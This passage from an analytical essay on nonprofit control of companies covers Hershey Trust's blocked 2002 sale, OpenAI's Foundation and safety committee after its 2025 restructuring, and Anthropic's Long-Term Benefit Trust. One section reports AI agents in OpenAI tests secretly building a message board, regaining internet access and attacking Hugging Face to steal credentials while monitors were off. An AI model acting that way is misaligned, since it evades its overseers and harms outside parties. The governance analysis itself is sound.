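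The Pennsylvania legislature made another sale much harder with a law signed on 6 November 2002. The law requires trustees of the state's charitable trusts to consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a major business they hold. If the founder gave the trust control of a listed company, the trustees must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling it. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary, for instance to avoid harming the trust's charitable purpose.

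### What the blocked sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used these weeks to estimate what the trust's control was costing. Their method, an event study, measures how far a share price moves on the day of some news beyond what the rest of the market would lead one to expect. They first looked at how Hershey's shares had moved with the S&P 500 index over the 100 trading days before the announcement, and fitted the equation

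expected return = λ + φ × market return,

where λ and φ are constants. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

| Date in 2002 | News | Share price before and after | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The planned sale becomes public | $62.50, $78.30 | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
| 4 September | The court forbids a sale | $75.60, $72.51 | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
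| 18 September | The market learns that the trustees have given up | $73.81, $65.00 | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row is off by a tenth because of rounding.)

Hershey's daily abnormal return normally had a standard deviation of about 1.2 percent, and the July jump was about 21 times that. Klick and Sitkoff also compared the three movements with those on 600 randomly chosen days. The July and 18 September movements still stood out clearly, but the one after the injunction was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the shares had an abnormal gain of 3 percent the next day. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually on 25 July, perhaps because of other news about food companies. Allowing for this reduces Hershey's abnormal return that day to 22.6 percent.

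Klick and Sitkoff multiplied 25.5 percent by the company's market value of $10.7 billion and concluded that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which about $850 million fell on the trust. But $10.7 billion was the company's value after the jump, and a percentage increase applies to the value before it. The loss is therefore nearer $2.2 billion, with about $700 million falling on the trust, which still supports their point.

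Klick and Sitkoff argue that the trustees had enough votes to impose any strategy that would make the company more valuable, so if they had been using those votes well, news of their departure should not have raised the share price. They also conclude that the attorney general, who was supposed to protect the trust, made it keep an asset that other owners valued more highly. They suspect that most elected attorneys general ignore charities until voters take an interest, and then do what the voters want. They caution that one trust can't show how large such losses are elsewhere.

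Klick and Sitkoff's study is better evidence against the supervisor than against the trustees. Buyers often pay extra for control, so the shares of a well-run company would probably have jumped too. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trustees should then have sold the company and collected the extra money for the school. But the trustees were trying to do that in 2002. Critics can still fairly blame them for waiting so long, and perhaps for giving up while their appeal was pending.

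### What the deed was meant to protect

The Hersheys created the trust to house and educate poor children, not to secure a high share price. The school already had more income than it spent, and it had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. The trustees would probably have left the lost $850 million unspent too, in which case no child lost a place because of it.

Opponents of the sale also said that Milton Hershey would have wanted the trustees to look after the town he built along with the factory. August Memmi, a township supervisor, told Florida Trend that if the company went, "we lose that identity." A share price doesn't account for that loss. Klick and Sitkoff calculate that $850 million is about $67,000 per resident of Hershey, or $62,000 per company employee. Some residents might think keeping the company was worth that much, but under the deed the money belonged to the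 school.

Klick and Sitkoff point out that the deed gave local orphans priority for places but gave the town itself nothing. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, the founder considered selling the company more than once, so he may not have been attached to it. The trust's control also protected jobs poorly. In 2007 the company announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, lay off 1,500 workers and open a factory in Mexico. Wrigley, by contrast, had made a promise about the local factories, though nobody can know whether it would have kept it.

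So the objection makes it doubtful that Fisher harmed any children, without showing that he was enforcing the deed.

The trust, with its undiversified portfolio, has grown to about $23.6 billion, roughly four times its value in 2002, according to *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock Into* (Tiarsmith, 2026). This doesn't show that the injunction was right, because American shares also rose greatly over those years and a diversified trust might have done better.

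The unspent money would have been a better reason for a supervisor to step in. In 1963 a court had let the trust use $50 million of it for a Pennsylvania State University medical centre in Hershey. In 1999 the trust asked to spend $25 million a year on a research and teaching institute. The request failed, and the judge who later blocked the sale found that the Hersheys had mainly wanted to care for as many children as the income allowed. Klick and Sitkoff see merit in letting courts broaden a trust's purpose when it has far more money than it can use, perhaps by having it open similar schools elsewhere. Trustees and an attorney general would find it harder to ignore the loss of $850 million if the trust had a use for every dollar.

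### A golf course and long-serving trustees

The new board kept control of the company and used it. In 2007 LeRoy Zimmerman, the trust's chair, complained that Hershey's shares had risen half as fast as the S&P 500 since January 2002. The chief executive resigned, and the trust replaced several of the company's directors. The trust also promised not to give up control, which ended informal merger talks with Cadbury. Zimmerman had once headed the office that supervised the trust, as attorney general of Pennsylvania, and he had advised opponents of the 2002 sale.

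In 2011 Robert Reese, a former member of the board, accused it of financial irregularities. According to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*, he withdrew the charges when the board did not retain him, but the attorney general's office continued to investigate. An advantage of a public supervisor is that it can continue an inquiry without the person who made the accusation. Debra Turner's lawsuit in California nearly ended because she lost her seat.

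The investigation covered trustees' pay and the purchase of a golf course with the school's money. It ended in 2013 with a settlement that limited trustees' pay and the number of posts each could hold in affiliated organisations. The attorney general held no public hearings and imposed no penalties.

Three years later the office intervened again because it doubted that the trust was complying, according to JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement*. In a letter described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016), it asked three trustees to resign and told the board to reduce its pay as agreed. By then trustees had collected millions of dollars in pay and perks, and two internal inquiries into possible conflicts of interest had cleared the people involved, as Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey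 School* notes.

A second settlement, in July 2016, limited trustees to ten years and set their pay at $110,000 a year, with adjustments for the cost of living. Five of the ten trustees had to leave by the end of 2017. Before electing anyone, the board must also give the attorney general 30 days' notice, with details of the candidate's experience and any relationship to sitting members (FOX43, 2016). The attorney general can therefore object before a trustee's friend is appointed, though the board still makes the choice.

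Two of the departing trustees, Joseph Senser and Robert Cavanaugh, had served since 2001, according to the Lincoln Daily News. They had kept their seats in 2002, when everyone who had voted to continue with the sale had to leave. With one more resignation and an expansion from ten members to thirteen, the board had nine places to fill, according to Fortune (2016), and it brought in a recruitment firm to help.

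The negotiations overlapped with another attempt to buy the company. Hershey's directors rejected a $23 billion bid from Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, on 30 June 2016, and Mondelez gave up on 29 August, according to the law journal MBELR. No bid could succeed without the trust, which by then had 81 percent of the votes (DuVall 2016, *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*). During the bid, the office that could challenge a sale in court was also deciding which trustees would have to leave, so a trustee who hoped to stay had a reason not to annoy it. This is a flaw in the arrangement, but it is not evidence that the office interfered with the bid.

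Kathleen Kane, the attorney general supervising the trust, was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it, and had lost her licence to practise law. Her deputy, Bruce Castor, agreed the main terms of the settlement with the trust. Kane was later convicted and resigned, but the settlement went ahead, which suggests that a supervising office with competent staff can still do its work under a discredited head.

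### The boards in 2026

The boards of the school and the trust company still overlap. Maria Kraus chairs both, and the same three people joined both in January 2026 (Milton Hershey School, 2026). One manages investment risk at an asset manager. Another, a native of nearby Harrisburg, helps run his family's technology distribution business. The third heads a health insurer in central and eastern Pennsylvania and was once deputy chief of staff to the state's governor.

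They seem well qualified, but because of the overlap, the same people decide how much of the trust's income the school should spend and judge how well the school spends it.

### Slow on pay, quick on the sale

The attorneys general did best with pay and length of service, which an official can easily check by comparing a salary with a limit or counting the years since a trustee joined. Even so, they took five years from Reese's complaint to reach a settlement with fixed term limits, and trustees who had joined in 2001 were still serving at the end of that time. The 2013 settlement also gave trustees little reason to fear the next inquiry, since the worst consequence was having to change their rules.

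Pennsylvania's attorneys general did much less about the trust's unspent money. An attorney general could ask a court to let the trust open schools in other states, but the parents of children at those schools wouldn't vote in Pennsylvania, as the people of Hershey do.

By contrast, Fisher stopped the sale in only six weeks. He acted fastest when an election was close. The sale was probably lawful, and his own staff had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. His election opponent also opposed the sale, so voting Fisher out would not have changed the policy.

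The episode also weakens the argument that a public supervisor who can only enforce a purpose is much less dangerous than one who can set it. That is true only if judges hold the supervisor to the founder's document. In 2002 a judge stopped the sale largely to protect a town that the deed gave no share of the income, and the legislature then wrote the town's interests into law. The damage was limited, since the school kept its money and the attorney general never got to run the company. But most of the trustees lost their seats after trying to do what many lawyers thought prudent, and their successors had good reason to keep the attorney general happy.

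Klick and Sitkoff tentatively favour supervisors with better incentives. They mention a larger role for the federal tax authorities, an independent federal agency, and letting donors sue. Letting donors sue would not have helped here, because both Hersheys were long dead. An appointed regulator would at least not have had to win an election, but a governor who wanted to protect the town could still have appointed someone who agreed.

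## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit can overrule the company it controls

In November 2023, most of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit lost their seats, as most of the Hershey trustees had, but their dispute was with the company they controlled rather than with an official who oversaw them. They had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive and choose their own successors, but within days they were bargaining over his dismissal and over who would succeed them.

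OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI incorporated in Delaware without shares, so no shareholders elect its directors. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled that company.

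### Five days in November 2023

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left that year: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. By November the board had not replaced any of them. Three of the remaining six worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

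The board had shrunk from nine members to six, so a majority now took four votes instead of five, and Sutskever and the three outsiders had exactly four. On Friday 17 November they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

Brockman resigned within hours. By Monday Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no seat on the board, had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless every director resigned and Altman came back. They proposed two new directors, Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their holdings at a price that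 valued the company at about $86 billion.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor became chair, with the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers as the third member. The outgoing directors kept Altman and Brockman off the new board and got Altman to accept an outside investigation. After a law firm finished the investigation in March 2024, the board reinstated Altman as a director and added three others.

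Legally, OpenAI's nonprofit board had filled its own vacancies, as a self-perpetuating board does. But the staff had proposed the man who became chair, and Altman took part in the talks about who would oversee him.

Investors could not vote the directors out, but the board was still vulnerable because employees could leave. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out most of its company's directors in 2025, the company kept its factories, its patents and nearly all its staff. Dismissing Altman was of little use to OpenAI's board if the employees left with him, because OpenAI would have kept its models but had few people to develop them, and it depended on Microsoft for capital and computing power.

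The directors may have hurt their own position by explaining so little. They might have kept more of the staff if they had filled the empty seats beforehand with people willing to defend the decision, and then given their reasons. Their failure shows that a board can lose even when it holds all the votes, though one case doesn't show that every such board would.

### What the attorneys general secured in 2025

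In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control and making it a separate charity working in areas such as health care and education. Investors had given OpenAI a strong reason to do this. In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim explains that $6.6 billion they had supplied in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business.

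OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object to its recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in this case are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings of Delaware hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser for the review. After prompting from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

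OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's main conditions are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware's version is similar.

The Foundation controls the company through shares called Class N stock. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or weaken the Class N rights. It also needs approval to issue most new shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock.

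The company's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' returns on most questions, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. Suppose releasing a model in June would earn $1 billion more than releasing it in September, but waiting would make it safer. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $1 billion against the risk, while OpenAI's directors must ignore it. They may still consider profit when they set prices or decide how to lobby, even if those decisions affect the mission.

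The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee made up of members of its board. Under a separate contract, the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The chair must not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as the first chair.

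The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut to the Class N rights. That gives the attorney general time to sue, but not a veto like the one English and Danish officials have. The Foundation must also give notice before it or the company moves its headquarters out of California, and the first numbered commitment in the memorandum is to keep both there. This clearly helps an attorney general who answers to Californian voters, but it is hard to see how it helps humanity as a whole.

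### What the nonprofit gave up

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of campaigners that includes former OpenAI employees, opposed the company's restructuring. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition judged the new structure much better than OpenAI's first proposal but worse than the old one, under which the nonprofit controlled the company's management and could put the mission above profit in every decision. The new structure ends the nonprofit's exclusive right to govern AGI and its entitlement to all profits above a cap.

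The Foundation gave up the capped-profit arrangement in exchange for 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that a fair price would have left the Foundation with more than half of the company.

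The Foundation no longer has sole power to remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate also lets shareholders remove them by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, Microsoft had roughly 27 percent of the company, and employees and other investors had 47 percent. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the others need about nine in ten of their own votes to reach two-thirds, which they can't do without Microsoft.

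If shareholders removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so they can't use this power to take over the board. The threat of removal could still make a director hesitate before voting for an expensive delay.

### Dismissing the chief executive now

The restructuring also changed the rule for dismissing the chief executive, which the 2023 board tried to do. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board was once enough. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, analysed the change as an expert witness for Musk, who was suing OpenAI and Altman for betraying the nonprofit's mission.

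In autumn 2026 the company's board had nine members, and Altman was the only employee among them. Dismissing him would therefore take six of the other eight votes, so any three of those eight directors could block it. The change would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, when all three outside directors voted against him, but it makes a divided board less able to act.

Despite the rule, the Foundation can probably still overrule the company about its chief executive, but only by first removing directors from the company's board. OpenAI states in *Our structure* that the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. If an ordinary majority of the Foundation's eleven directors is enough, six of them could remove the company directors who supported Altman, and the remaining company directors could then dismiss him. Everyone involved would remember that most of the staff threatened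 to resign after the board dismissed him in 2023.

### The same people on two boards

The Foundation directors who would have to purge the company's board mostly sit on it themselves. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, were on both boards. OpenAI says it arranged this so that the mission and commercial success would advance together, and to avoid fragmented governance. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result the industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance.

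The explanation has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing. But in Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish study, the overlap associated with the highest profits was at most a quarter of the foundation's board, while at OpenAI it was seven-eighths.

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. On 9 September it added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to the Foundation's board alone. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's first year under the deal, this met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline but was the bare minimum.

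That is a little harsh on Christiano, whose expertise makes him better placed than most people to question the company's safety claims. But OpenAI had said on its website that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that one of the seven people then on both boards would give up a company seat, and none of them did. The two July appointments raised that number to nine, so the Foundation's board now has nine members with a company role and two without.

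If the nine directors on both boards stay loyal to the mission when they act for the Foundation, the overlap does little harm. OpenAI must train them every year in the duties they owe to each board. The company's own compliance chief provides this training with outside lawyers, but training can hardly change the fact that the directors judge their own decisions in the Foundation's meetings. *Not For Private Gain* warned in 2025 that if most of them put the company first, the Foundation's control would mean almost nothing. Class N would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

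### Directors who do business with OpenAI

The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides whether its own members meet that standard.

Several directors have other dealings with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit to list some of them:

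- About two months after the deal with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company from which OpenAI has discussed buying power.
- Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI partner.

In its later audit, Not For Private Gain (2026) added that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. It argued that a majority of the directors had business ties that could affect their judgement when the mission and the company's finances conflict.

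These ties don't prove that anyone acted improperly. A company of OpenAI's size buys from and sells to many others, and a bank's chief executive may not care much whether a model comes out in June or September. The supplier contracts are more worrying, because a director with shares in a chip maker gains if OpenAI decides to build faster, a decision a cautious overseer might have to resist. Eldar and Ørberg would bar anyone with a financial interest in the company from a custodian's board. It would be sensible to extend that ban to people with large stakes in the company's suppliers.

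### Two delays

The best evidence that the Foundation can overrule the company is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up a release many other times. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows when the delays happened or why.

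Kolter was testifying under oath, and getting the company to obey a formal request is more than the 2023 board managed. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, whatever their legal structure, they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". OpenAI's committee seems to have slowed the company at least twice, which undercuts the broadest version of that claim.

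The more the delays hurt the company, the stronger the evidence that the committee has power over it. A company might wait three days for a missing test result anyway, but waiting three months while a rival takes its customers would be a real sacrifice. The company may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asks for little. Lévesque could still be right about the decisions that matter most.

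The committee's members are part-time, and OpenAI has thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any employee whose job was to help oversee the company, although the memorandum obliges the company to give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs. In March 2026 the Foundation announced heads for its work on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, a finance chief and a director of operations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). But their jobs are to give money away and run the office. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, has many employees who know its company's field.

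Taylor chairs the body that is supposed to check whether the company ensures safety, and he too seems to see the Foundation this way. Asked at the trial whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer shouldn't be read as a full account of the Foundation's duties.

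### The Hugging Face incident

Kolter gave evidence on 12 May 2026. By coincidence, OpenAI's researchers later traced an unauthorised message board inside the company's systems to the same day. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had set it up and were using it to communicate when they were supposed to be working in isolation.

Not For Private Gain reconstructs what followed, mostly from OpenAI's own reports. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair wiped the message board, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet. Over a weekend about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company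 that hosts AI models for other developers. They stole credentials and copied private code.

OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. It has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know what part the Safety and Security Committee played in this before the attack. It may never have heard about the message board, which would mean that it lacks information, or it may have known and agreed with the staff who let the tests continue, in which case it is not cautious enough.

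Part of the problem may be that somebody has to ask the committee for approval before a release date, while an internal test can go on for weeks without anyone having to ask. The memorandum lets the committee review how the company develops models as well as how it releases them, so tests seem to fall within its authority. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval, or explained which decisions it counts as matters of safety and security. If restarting a hacking test three days after the agents crashed a server doesn't count, the right of approval is much narrower than it sounds.

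OpenAI's policy for judging dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework, didn't clarify this. Not For Private Gain observes that as of September 2026, the framework hadn't been updated since April 2025. It predated the restructuring and left out the committee's power to stop a release.

OpenAI's response was more serious than its conduct beforehand. It slowed some of its training, promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and said the committee would oversee the investigation. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If their findings reach the committee directly, it will have a source of information other than the managers it oversees. It would be better still if the committee chose the assessors.

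Letting the committee oversee the investigation is awkward, though, because it is responsible for reviewing the company's safety practices. Honest investigators would have to consider whether the committee itself missed something. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was in the same position when it blamed a board it had elected.

### A $167 billion interest in growth

The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delay. *The New York Times* obtained its tax filing in December 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main figures. The nonprofit had about $14 million at the start of 2025, and by the end of the year it had $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares.

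The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in America by assets, and almost all its money is in OpenAI. If a delayed release lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation's equity alone would fall by $1.4 billion. For comparison, in March 2026 it pledged to give away at least $1 billion over the next year. Its right to extra shares adds to the temptation to avoid delays, since it pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could bias the committee towards speed.

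The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when safety is at stake. But the Foundation is a shareholder that spends its money on the mission, so a director could sincerely think that a quicker release would benefit humanity by paying for more medical research. On a strict reading, the rule excludes this argument because the benefit comes through the value of the shares. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a director had made it.

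The nonprofit's charitable spending has grown quickly from almost nothing. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) found in tax records that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it set up the company. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million of that, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

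That is a large sum, but Not For Private Gain points out that it is less than 1 percent of the Foundation's assets a year, while a private foundation would have to spend about 5 percent. The Foundation can reply that its shares aren't yet easy to sell. In any case, grants are weak evidence about oversight. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that it was equally important whether OpenAI's product served humanity as its founders had envisioned.

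### Can the attorneys general enforce the deal?

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets properly and made safety a priority. The memorandum with OpenAI gives his office some means of checking this. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent.

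| Condition | Public record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | It still holds the Class N stock; no sign that it has removed anyone |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The committee can halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The rule is in the company's certificate; Not For Private Gain doubts that the company followed it before the Hugging Face attack |
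| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | The contract is private; no known oversight staff |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Altman is the only employee, but several others have business ties |
| The company publishes a report on its mission every year | None by September 2026, with the first due around the end of October |

The conditions that OpenAI has most clearly met are easy to check, like the limits on pay and service at Hershey. Anyone can count the directors who sit on one board. It is harder to check whether a director ignored the share price in a meeting, because an official would need minutes and witnesses and might still be unable to tell.

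The annual report could help, but the company writes it. Ebrahim notes that the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about the good and harm the company does. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to report when the committee used its powers, what staff it has, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, which the company could do without mentioning the committee.

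The mission's wording gives the supervisors little firm guidance. Ebrahim noticed that the nonprofit's 2024 tax form had dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission. The legal effect is probably small, because the memorandum ties OpenAI to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, not the one in its tax forms, and separately requires it to put the mission first on safety questions. But the change suggests that the people who run a charity can easily start describing its purpose differently.

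The strongest test of the supervisors is now under way. In September 2026 the California attorney general's office said it was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents. California can ask what the committee knew, which no campaign group can do, and can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglected their duty to oversee the company. But an elected official would be expected to open at least an inquiry after an event that made headlines around the world. If Bonta's office had asked about the tests in June, when the public was not paying attention, that would have been better evidence of how well the deal works.

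### A public offering

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026), and it aims to list in 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the listing.

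Under the memorandum, the Class N powers should survive a public offering of ordinary shares, because they last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. Any change that weakened them would need the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to the attorney general. The more realistic danger is that the Foundation agrees to such a change, perhaps because bankers say new investors would pay more if the powers were weaker. Nine of the eleven people deciding would also be directors of the company raising the money.

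The committee's right of approval, which depends on a private contract between the Foundation and the company, is less certain. OpenAI must promptly show the attorney general any material amendment, but the memorandum doesn't say it must do so in advance. It does require advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which ought to cover most amendments that matter.

A listing would change the pressure on the people who hold these rights, even if every right survives. New shares would dilute the Foundation's 26 percent stake. If it fell to 15 percent, the other shareholders would need about 78 percent of their own votes to remove a director, down from 90. The Foundation would also have to sell shares to make grants on a scale that matches its wealth, reducing its stake further.

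OpenAI's need for money may limit the nonprofit more than votes do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the company's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. A company losing that much has to keep investors willing to supply more money. If the committee halted a major release after a listing, the share price would fall within minutes, reducing the value of the shares held by thousands of employees. Employees took three days to organise against the board after it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

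## Whether Anthropic's trust is independent of the company's founders

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. In November 2026 the company and its founders raised $107.3 billion by selling shares to the public and to a group of technology companies, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The buyers got very little say in who runs the company, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and Anthropic's seven founders control the election of the rest.

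The trust is more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in two respects. None of its trustees sits on Anthropic's board, whereas nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's company. The trust also owns nothing that gains value when Anthropic grows. Anthropic is putting 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund, but the fund is separate from the trust. Doubts about the trust's independence mostly concern the founders, who learn early whom the trustees want to add and may be able to overrule them.

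### How trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and since then sitting trustees have elected new ones in consultation with the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the rules given in the final prospectus, the document that explains the shares to investors. Trustees elect new members by majority vote, but must first notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

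Such short terms make it easy to remove a trustee. The other trustees don't have to prove misconduct, because they can let the term run out, as Debra Turner's colleagues did in California. This would help them drop someone who does no work, but it also gives a dissenter little protection.

The founders have no vote on who becomes a trustee, but Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that is told first about new trustees. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors on such a committee. According to a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects a majority of its board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The committee can't veto a new trustee, but if the trustees have several good candidates and want to get along with management, a mild objection could be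 enough to change their choice.

These were the trustees when Anthropic went public:

| Trustee | Main occupation | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 |
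| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | October 2026 |
| Vacant since August 2026 | | |

The trust was short of people for most of 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that the terms of two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, ended in January and only one person joined. That left three trustees until July, when Bernanke became the fourth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A month later the number fell back to three. If three trustees decide by majority, two people can choose most of the directors of a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May.

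The August vacancy arose because Cuéllar, the former judge who joined the trust in January, became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. He had planned to return to Stanford in the summer. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favours as a trustee. But his move is more worrying than the vacancy itself, because a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning shares. Anthropic could easily reduce this problem by refusing to hire trustees until a few years after they leave the trust.

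Pay could create a similar dependence, even though Anthropic says that trustees have no financial stake in the company. At Hershey, the attorney general had to limit trustees' pay.

### The directors it has elected

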